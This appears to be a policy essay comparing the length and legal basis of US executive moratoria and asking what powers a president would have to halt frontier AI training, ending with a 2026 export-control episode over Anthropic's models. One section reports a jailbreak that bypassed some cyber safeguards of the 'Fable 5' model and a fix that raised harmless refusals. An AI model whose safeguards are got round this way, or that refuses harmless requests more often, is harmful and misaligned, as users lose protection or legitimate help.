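Carter gave up reprocessing at home mainly to influence other governments. Brzezinski had told him in *Funding for the Clinch River Reactor* that those governments would have to make "profound changes in their own energy plans", and that the United States had to show it would share the sacrifice. The commission similarly argued in 1978 that nobody would believe Americans were concerned about plutonium if they reprocessed fuel while telling others not to.

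Reprocessing is a better test of this theory than Clinch River, because Congress kept paying for the reactor while commercial reprocessing stopped. The example was still imperfect, because the government continued to reprocess fuel for its weapons programme at Savannah River, next to Barnwell.

Carter's main forum for persuasion was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which began in October 1977. The participating governments agreed at the outset that it would be a technical study and not a negotiation, so its findings would bind nobody. Their nine-volume report, published in March 1980, did not identify a fuel cycle that would remove the risk of weapons, and it left each country to make its own choice. France, West Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union all kept their breeder programmes.

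Carter had more leverage over countries that used American fuel, but he was reluctant to use it against allies. In September 1977, five months after his announcement, he agreed to let Japan open a reprocessing plant at Tokai and process American-supplied fuel there, at first for two years.

American pressure worked better on exports. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978, after both Ford and Carter objected. The withdrawal probably slowed Pakistan's efforts to get plutonium, but Pakistan made its first bombs with enriched uranium instead. France seems more likely to have withdrawn because of direct pressure than because of the example the United States set by leaving a reprocessing plant in South Carolina idle.

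Reagan soon gave up the wider campaign. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, one of his officials said in September 1981 that the United States would stop trying to hold back breeders and reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, where it saw no risk of weapons spreading.

Most foreign breeders later failed. West Germany finished its plant at Kalkar in the mid-1980s but abandoned it in 1991 without starting it. Britain closed its prototype in 1994, and France decided in 1997 to close its large breeder after about a decade of poor operation. Japan's Monju reactor leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government abandoned it in 2016. Russia still operates two large breeders.

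Sokolski attributes the Western and Japanese closures largely to cheap uranium, along with the expense and difficulty of running breeders. The timing supports him, since the closures came between 14 and 39 years after Carter's appeal, long after the United States had stopped making it.

Reprocessing survived better than breeders did. France, Japan and Russia developed large reprocessing programmes, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, and Britain reprocessed fuel until 2022. With few breeders to use the separated plutonium, much of it went into storage, and the stockpiles Carter had hoped to prevent built up in other countries. Britain alone now holds more than 100 tons.

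## How long have other executive moratoria lasted?

Carter's defeat over the Clinch River reactor was unusual. In the best-known comparable cases, Congress did not keep the work going for long against the president's wishes. Those halts ended when a court struck them down, an agency lifted them or a new president reversed them. The table compares seven American halts, including Carter's deferral of reprocessing, but omits Clinch River because Carter failed to stop that project.

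| What stopped | Who paid for the activity | Legal tool | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 bomber production | Government | Budget decision, then a rescission by Congress | 4 years 3 months, from June 1977 | Reagan ordered a new version |
| Commercial reprocessing | Private companies | Presidential statement, then a halt to licensing | 4 years 6 months, from April 1977 | Reagan lifted it |
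| Explosive nuclear tests | Government | Law passed by Congress | 34 years by September 2026 | Still in place, though the legal ban lapsed in 1998 |
| Deepwater drilling | Private companies | Interior Department orders | 4½ months, from May 2010, with a three-week gap | The department lifted it early |
| Gain-of-function research | Mostly government | Refusal of new grants | 3 years 2 months, from October 2014 | New rules for reviewing experiments |
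| New gas export approvals | Private companies | Energy Department stopped deciding applications | Just under a year, from January 2024 | Trump reversed it |
| Wind farm approvals | Mostly private companies | Presidential memorandum | 10½ months, from January 2025 | A federal court struck it down |

These hand-picked cases are famous because people fought over them. A halt that an agency quietly dropped after a month would have left much less of a record, so the cases can show how particular halts ended, but not what share of halts fail or how long a typical one lasts. In every halt on private activity, the companies needed a federal permit or licence, which AI developers do not need.

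The halts on publicly funded work all lasted more than three years, while those on drilling, gas and wind ended within a year. The source of funding cannot fully explain this difference, because private companies also paid for the Barnwell reprocessing plant, and Carter's halt there lasted as long as his halt on the bomber.

### The bomber Congress agreed to cancel

On 30 June 1977, twelve weeks after the breeder announcement, Carter cancelled production of the B-1, a bomber meant to replace the ageing B-52. Ford's long-range budget had included 244 of them, according to National Security Journal. Carter's chances in Congress looked no better than they did with the Clinch River reactor. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* reports that the House had voted 243–178 two days before the cancellation to keep $1.5 billion for five of the aircraft. The programme also had contractors in 48 states, according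 to a Responsible Statecraft article by someone who lobbied against the bomber.

Congress nevertheless came round to Carter's view. On 18 July the Senate voted 59–36 to cut the bomber's production money from the next defence budget, according to Voteview. The House agreed on 8 September, 202–199. Opponents of the bomber had gained 24 votes in the House in ten weeks, while Carter's opposition to Clinch River seems to have changed few votes there.

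Money that Congress had already appropriated was harder to cancel. In his *Budget Rescissions Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1977) of 19 July, Carter asked Congress to cancel $462 million for two more bombers. GAO complained in August that the administration had started closing down the programme before formally notifying Congress. Congress had not approved the request by October, so under the 1974 Impoundment Control Act Carter could no longer withhold the money. The House refused the rescission again on 6 December, by 191 votes to 166, then accepted it on 22 February 1978, by 234 to 182. The rescission became law in the same bill that gave Clinch River $80 million.

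The bomber and the reactor went through the same Congress, the same procedure and eventually the same bill, with opposite results. The Responsible Statecraft account mostly credits the Air Force, which was unenthusiastic about the B-1 because of its cost. The 1976 Democratic platform had also promised to cancel the bomber. These explanations come from a participant on the winning side, but the contrast with Clinch River supports them, since the electric utilities and reactor manufacturers never wavered in their support for the reactor. Carter also had a substitute for the B-1 ready, the cruise missile, which older bombers could carry, while his alternatives to Clinch River came late and kept changing.

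Carter also let the bomber's research programme continue. The day after the Senate cut production, it voted 71 to 27 against taking $200 million from B-1 research and development. Test flights continued into 1981, so Reagan inherited a working design, and on 2 October 1981 he announced that the Air Force would buy 100 of a modified version, the B-1B, which was still in service in 2025. Congress had made the cancellation of production lawful but had not prohibited restarting it.

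### Three years without grants

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, sometimes to learn how a virus might become more dangerous to people. After a series of safety failures at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding some of this work on 17 October 2014. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stated in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that it would give no new money to projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread between them through the air.

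The government could pause these experiments without impounding any money. Congress had funded medical research in general and had not ordered these particular experiments, so NIH could spend the money on other projects. Carter could not do this with Clinch River, because Congress had named the project in law.

A funding pause did not bind scientists who had other sources of money. The government could only ask them to stop voluntarily.

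The pause ended on 19 December 2017, eleven months after Obama left office. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains that the health department had adopted a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. The government had promised such a review when it announced the pause, so ending it was not simply a reversal. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the change, but some thought the framework left important questions unanswered, including how scientists should publish risky results.

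Trump imposed a broader halt by executive order on 5 May 2025. He told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House had written a new policy, which he wanted within 120 days. He also ended federal support for such research in countries including China and Iran. For work without federal funding, he asked his officials for a strategy and told them to propose legislation wherever their existing powers fell short, which suggests he thought he might need Congress to control private laboratories.

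### Drilling, gas and wind

When an agency stops issuing permits, the companies that want them can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must show that it considered the relevant facts and give a reasonable explanation for its choice. Challengers used the act against all three recent halts on energy projects, and each time a district judge sided with them.

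The drilling case began with the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, which killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. According to the 2010 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, the companies that sued built and operated the ships that served the rigs but did not drill wells themselves, and one group of them had more than 10,000 employees.

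Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, after 25 days. According to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, he saw no evidence that Salazar had weighed safety against the government's policy of developing its oil leases or considered any alternative to a general ban. The government asked the Fifth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, to suspend Feldman's order during the appeal, but the judges refused by two votes to one on 8 July (Legal Planet, *Stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision*, 2010).

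Four days later Salazar issued another moratorium. It covered rigs with certain equipment instead of rigs in a certain depth of water, and would run until the end of November, according to OMB Watch's *Courts Block Deepwater Drilling Moratorium, Salazar Issues Revisions in Response*. The companies accused him of defying the court. In September the Fifth Circuit (2010) dismissed the government's appeal as moot because the May order no longer existed. One judge dissented, arguing that the court had a duty to decide whether that order had been arbitrary. In 2013 the court ruled 2–1 that the department had not been in contempt, even though its replacement order had the same effect, according to Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013).

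Salazar lifted the July order on 12 October 2010, about seven weeks early. But the department issued its first new permit for the kind of well it had banned only at the end of February 2011, nine months after the original moratorium began. The companies therefore waited longer than the six months Salazar first announced, even though they had won in court.

The states that challenged the gas export pause had a similar experience. Companies need the Energy Department's approval to export liquefied natural gas. In January 2024, the Biden administration stopped granting new approvals for exports to countries without a free trade agreement with the United States so it could study how rising exports affect the climate and the economy. Terminals that already had approval could continue exporting.

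Sixteen Republican-led states sued, according to the Associated Press' *Biden administration can't pause consideration of natural gas export projects* (2024). Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal court judge bans Biden administration LNG export pause, immediate impact unclear* (2024) reports that Judge James Cain suspended the pause on 1 July, calling it "completely without reason or logic". But he did not approve any project. In Axios' *Biden's LNG limbo ... is now in limbo* (2024), Craig Segall, a lawyer at a climate group that supported the pause, pointed out that the law sets no deadline for a decision and requires only that the department be "expeditious". A careful review could take months with or without a formal pause.

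Segall was largely right. During the rest of Biden's term, the department approved one short-term licence, for a plant in Mexico. Trump reversed the policy on his first day in office, and the states and the government then agreed to drop the case because there was nothing left to dispute, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to stop issuing new leases and permits for wind farms while they reviewed how they granted them. The order froze dozens of projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Ban on Wind Energy Projects Ruled Illegal by US Judge* (2025). Seventeen states, the District of Columbia and a clean energy group sued. Judge Patti Saris struck the order down on 8 December 2025 (Daly and McDermott, *Federal judge throws out Trump order blocking development of wind energy*, 2025). Her ruling applied nationwide, according to Troutman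 Pepper Locke's *Spin Doctor* (2025).

The judge found that the agencies "candidly concede" that they had considered only one factor, the president's direction to stop (Joselow and Plumer, 2025, *Federal Judge Finds Trump’s Halt on Wind Energy Is Illegal*). She also criticised the government for calling the halt temporary without giving a timetable for the review (Washington Examiner, *Trump order halting wind energy projects is unlawful, judge rules*).

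The wind ruling helps explain why Carter's reprocessing halt survived its court challenge in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also stopped at a president's request, but it gave its own reasons and a rough end date. Carter's reasons also concerned foreign policy, where courts usually defer to the president. A halt on private activity can therefore last for years if the agency can explain it and the companies do not keep suing.

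In all three energy rulings, the judges objected to how officials had justified a particular pause without denying that the government could pause approvals, so officials could try again with a better explanation. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Vacates Trump’s Order Stopping Review and Approval of Wind Farms* (2025) predicted that the wind decision might change little, because the administration had other ways to obstruct the industry. Two weeks later the Interior Department ordered five offshore wind farms already under construction to stop, this time citing national security. By early February 2026 judges had allowed work on all five to resume.

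Developers whose permits had stalled were in a weaker position. A judge can quickly let a company continue building an approved project, but cannot easily make an agency approve a new one. For the same reason, officials found it easier to delay a new gas terminal than to stop a half-built wind farm.

### The test moratorium Congress wrote

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. By then Russia had already suspended its tests, and majorities in both chambers of Congress wanted the United States to do the same. In June the House had voted 237–167 to add a one-year moratorium to a defence bill, according to the League of Conservation Voters. On 3 August the Senate voted 68–26 for a stricter plan. League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* sets out its terms:

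- no tests for nine months;
- up to 15 tests over the next three and a quarter years, to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons;
- no underground tests after 30 September 1996, unless Russia or its partners in the Commonwealth of Independent States tested after that date.

President George H. W. Bush opposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* on an earlier version of the legislation argued that underground tests kept the nuclear deterrent credible and that a moratorium would delay safety improvements. Bush's defence secretary, Dick Cheney, called the Senate plan "irresponsible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

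The June vote suggests that a veto could have survived, because only 59 percent of the House had supported a moratorium. But the Senate had attached its plan to a $22 billion energy and water bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush signed the bill on 2 October, a month before the presidential election. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* records that he praised the accelerator's 7,000 jobs and 23,000 contracts, then listed the testing limits among the bill's "objectionable provisions". Supporters of Clinch River had used the same tactic on Carter in 1978 to keep a programme alive.

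Congress included an exception in the final law, which is often wrongly described as a permanent ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes the text, which prohibits American underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state" conducts one. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and the prohibition lapsed. The United States signed a treaty in 1996 that would ban all nuclear tests, but the Senate refused to ratify it in 1999. The halt has therefore depended on presidents choosing not to test for most of the past three decades.

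From the beginning, presidents showed more restraint than the law required. Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, used none of the 15 tests Congress had allowed. His administration paid for computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments that let the weapons laboratories maintain the warheads without exploding them. The United States had also conducted more than 1,000 tests, more than any other country, so it had less to learn from another one than its rivals did. Experts told Losey (2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

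In autumn 2025 Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does the testing. It was also unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle this.

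The Energy Department was still using conventional explosives almost a year later. On 30 September 2026, its nuclear weapons agency set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly conducting such tests. Proof of a Chinese test would give a president a stronger political reason to resume testing, but it would not change American law, since the ban lapsed long ago.

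This halt began largely because of Congress, since Bush would not have chosen it. The law explains less about why the halt has lasted. It gave the government four years to develop other ways to maintain its weapons, and after that neither the laboratories nor the armed forces depended on test explosions. The B-1 cancellation had no such protection in 1981, when Reagan wanted a new bomber and the Air Force was glad to have one.

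### How long do executive orders survive?

Political science research on executive orders, the formal directives that tell federal agencies how to carry out the law, gives some idea of how often presidents undo their predecessors' work. It covers far more decisions than the seven halts in the table, but none of those halts was an executive order, and most executive orders do not stop anything.

Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) covers executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order still in force will be revoked at a given time. The estimates given here come from unsigned study notes, Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, which are a weak source for exact figures. Presidents revoked about 25 percent of the orders. The risk was 20 percent lower for orders issued when the president's opponents controlled at least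 part of Congress, 30 percent lower for orders based on a recent law, and 24 percent lower for orders on foreign policy than for domestic ones. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* confirms the general finding that orders issued during conflict between the branches are less likely to be revoked. She attributes this to the greater care and consensus that go into an order when a president expects opposition.

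These estimates may be less reliable than they look. Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found errors in the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. A single order by Reagan in 1986 accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data. It cancelled about 360 orders, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. Correcting the errors did not change the results much, but adding or removing control variables could make most of the estimated effects disappear or change direction. The most reliable result was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with.

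Lowande and Poznansky sorted nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 by how hard their effects would be to reverse. Some orders give away land, move property or assign staff to a new task, and cancelling them later does not undo their effects. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these hard-to-reverse orders and 30 percent of the rest. A moratorium mostly belongs in the second group, because it works only as long as officials keep enforcing it.

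An order had, on average, an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and a successor from the other party raised this by about 4.5 percentage points. Of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, presidents later revoked 31 percent and amended 21 percent, according to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*. A president can also leave an order in place and stop enforcing it, which these figures would not capture.

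Averages going back to 1937 may also be a poor guide to present politics. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump eleven of Obama's in 2017. On 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Biden's main order on AI (Rudalevige, *Swept Away*, 2026). A year later he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 64 percent (The Washington Times, 2026). If later presidents follow his example, a disputed moratorium that rests only on an executive order will probably not outlast a change of party in the White House.

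## What could a president do to stop frontier training?

Carter and Congress fought over money that Congress had already appropriated for the Clinch River reactor, where the government was paying about 90 percent of the cost. A president who wanted to stop frontier training would have almost no such money to withhold, because companies pay for training out of revenue, investment and loans. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Federal agencies were reporting about $3 billion a year for AI research, excluding much military work. The comparison is loose, since the same data centres also run finished models for customers, but even if only a tenth of the companies' spending went to training, it would be more than ten times the federal research budget.

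The president would therefore have to order private companies to stop, and would need legal authority to do so. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. For the same reason, an executive order not authorised by a statute can direct federal agencies but cannot stop a company from training a model in its own data centre.

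### Contracts, land and computers

The government has some leverage over AI companies because it buys their products. Congress rarely names a particular model in a spending law, so a president could usually switch to another company without impounding funds.

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, and in June it released its most powerful models yet. Losing the Pentagon's business did not stop Anthropic from developing new models, though Bove writes that the company still relies heavily on federal contracts.

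Federal land gives a president even less influence. In 2025 the Energy Department offered four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which are near the two nuclear projects Carter tried to stop. A later president could withdraw the offer, but most data centres are on private land. The national laboratories' supercomputers also give a president little influence, because they mainly serve government and university scientists, while the leading AI companies own or rent their chips.

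### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The broadest emergency law for economic matters is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Carter signed in December 1977. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The act allows the president to block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. It mostly does not cover an American company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas.

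The act's reach is uncertain even for foreign users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Congress has barred presidents from using the act to control "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers.

A president might have more success with imports. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best AI chips, and the act does mention prohibiting imports. An import ban would slow the construction of new data centres, but companies could keep training on the chips they already had. It would also hurt other businesses that needed those chips.

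Any such plan would now have to overcome the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs. Donald Trump had used IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, the Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs. The vote was 6–3, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), but the six justices disagreed about the reasoning.

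Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a court will find that a statute gives the executive a power of great economic and political importance only if Congress granted it clearly, not in vague or general words. The government had hoped that emergencies and foreign affairs would be treated differently. Roberts disagreed, writing that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026).

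Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion, according to Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That gave the doctrine three votes, short of a majority. The other three justices on the winning side, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, concluded without it that the act gave Trump no power to impose tariffs.

A frontier pause would very likely count as a major question, since it would halt the main activity of a huge industry under laws that never mention it. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would presumably want clear permission from Congress. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might be more willing to accept a broad reading, but they have just shown that they will reject one the statute's words do not support.

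The tariff case also shows that a president can act without valid authority for about a year. Trump imposed the first of the tariffs in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but suspended their own decisions during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A pause with equally weak legal support could last as long if judges treated it the same way, though they blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium in less than a month.

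### The Defense Production Act and Biden's 2023 order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more useful because it covers domestic industry. A president can use it to make companies fill defence orders before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities as national defence requires. It also lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Most of these powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

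Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the power to demand information. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and share their safety test results. A second set of rules would have made cloud computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these as the order's only two principal regulations on AI and cloud companies, and as small compared with what Trump has since done.

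Biden's order did apply to training inside the United States, but a company that reported a training run could still carry it out. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

The most plausible way for a president to stop training under the same act would be to allocate chips or data centres to defence work, leaving fewer for new models. But Congress wrote the act to increase industrial production, and a president who used it to shut production down would invite the same objection that defeated the tariffs. If the government took over the data centres and left them idle, it would struggle to argue that defence needed them.

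A less familiar part of the act might help more. With the president's approval, it lets competing companies make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and it gives them some protection from antitrust law. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have supported a coordinated slowdown, but without that protection, an agreement to hold back a product could expose the companies to antitrust lawsuits. The president would still have to show that the agreement helped national defence, and no company would have to sign it.

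### The order Trump nearly signed in May

Trump's attempt to deal with frontier models began as a voluntary scheme. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the guests were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who had previously run AI policy at the White House, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

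The draft was mild. Developers could ask whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" and, if it was, could let the government examine it before release. The draft also included a disclaimer that it did not create a licensing system.

The calls delayed the order by twelve days and led to a shorter review. Trump signed the revised version in private on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, although some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR found only one other notable change, a formal role for the commerce secretary in the consultations. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft.

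The licensing clause that survived in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is narrower than the promise many readers took it for. Under the clause, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models, and a later section preserves any authority that an agency already has by law. The order therefore created no licensing power, but it did not stop an agency from finding one elsewhere, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

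### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

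On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

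Although Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models, Anthropic turned both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

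| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic turns off both models |
| 18 June | Four House members, two from each party, question the legal basis |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
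| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when officials asked. Anthropic called it a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too.

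Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre had tested both the original and the new safeguards for Fable 5 and found both extraordinarily strong.

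The controls ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power for research. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to deal with security risks and to work with the government on future releases, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

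No judge ruled on the export controls. Legion dropped its lawsuit once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A court would have had to act very fast to block the controls before they ended, since they lasted a week less than the first drilling moratorium did before a judge blocked it. Challengers also had fewer legal arguments than the oil and wind companies, because the export control law exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion argued instead that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

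### Is using a model an export?

Legion might well have won. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if its product might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials call this an "is informed" letter, and had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

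The regulation targets particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. The House members asked about the other provision. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that Lutnick's letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

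The largest doubt concerns the word "export". Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an engineer in an American office exports the secret design of a missile part by giving it to a foreign colleague there. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, fit this rule fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

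Customers never receive the model's weights. They send questions to a model running on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and they get back answers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. It had also decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The House evidently saw a gap in the law, since in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

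The government could answer that a foreign company can learn a lot from a model's replies. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the country as an export.

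Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the department. He thought its legal framework was at least plausible, and suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might be controlled technology. That theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a total ban on foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

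The department might have had a better case if Trump had kept one of Biden's last rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced models on the list of controlled exports. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, with no listed category for a frontier model, it had to rely on a private letter. It could still create a category. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary one for newly controlled items, which would at least let every developer see the rules.

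### From release to training

Lutnick's letter covered two models that Anthropic had already trained and did not restrict the training of later ones. Advocates of a frontier pause see danger in training the model at all. A ban on foreign customers would not address that danger, because a company could still train a new model, keep it private, and use it in its own research.

Export controls could affect training most directly by restricting who can work on it. If the government put export controls on the weights of every new frontier model, foreign employees who were not permanent residents would need a licence to handle them. Rozenshtein warns that this would make it very hard for American companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. Training might slow considerably, but citizens and permanent residents could continue it.

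The controls could also hurt training by cutting off the income that pays for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove noted that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at any time. Eighteen days was too short to do serious financial damage, but a year-long ban on all the leading companies would give investors much less reason to fund the next generation of models. It would also give the companies a strong reason to sue, and a court that rejected the department's definition of an export would end the ban.

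Such a ban would require letters to only a few American companies, so a president could issue it quickly. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. The ban would not affect the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which the Center also counts as frontier developers.

The June letter most affected companies that did not receive one. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center opposes Trump politically, but Kessler's testimony supports its description. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer stayed out of the voluntary process,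 and that companies now understood this. In early August the administration reportedly finished the rules for that process and chose not to publish them.

A president who favoured a frontier pause could make the same kind of request about training. OpenAI was willing to wait twelve days for permission to sell a finished product, but a company asked to stop training for a year would be giving up far more and would have good reason to doubt that the government could lawfully punish a refusal. Anthropic refused the request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and complied only when it received an order with penalties attached. No statute clearly allows a president to issue such an order against training inside the United States.

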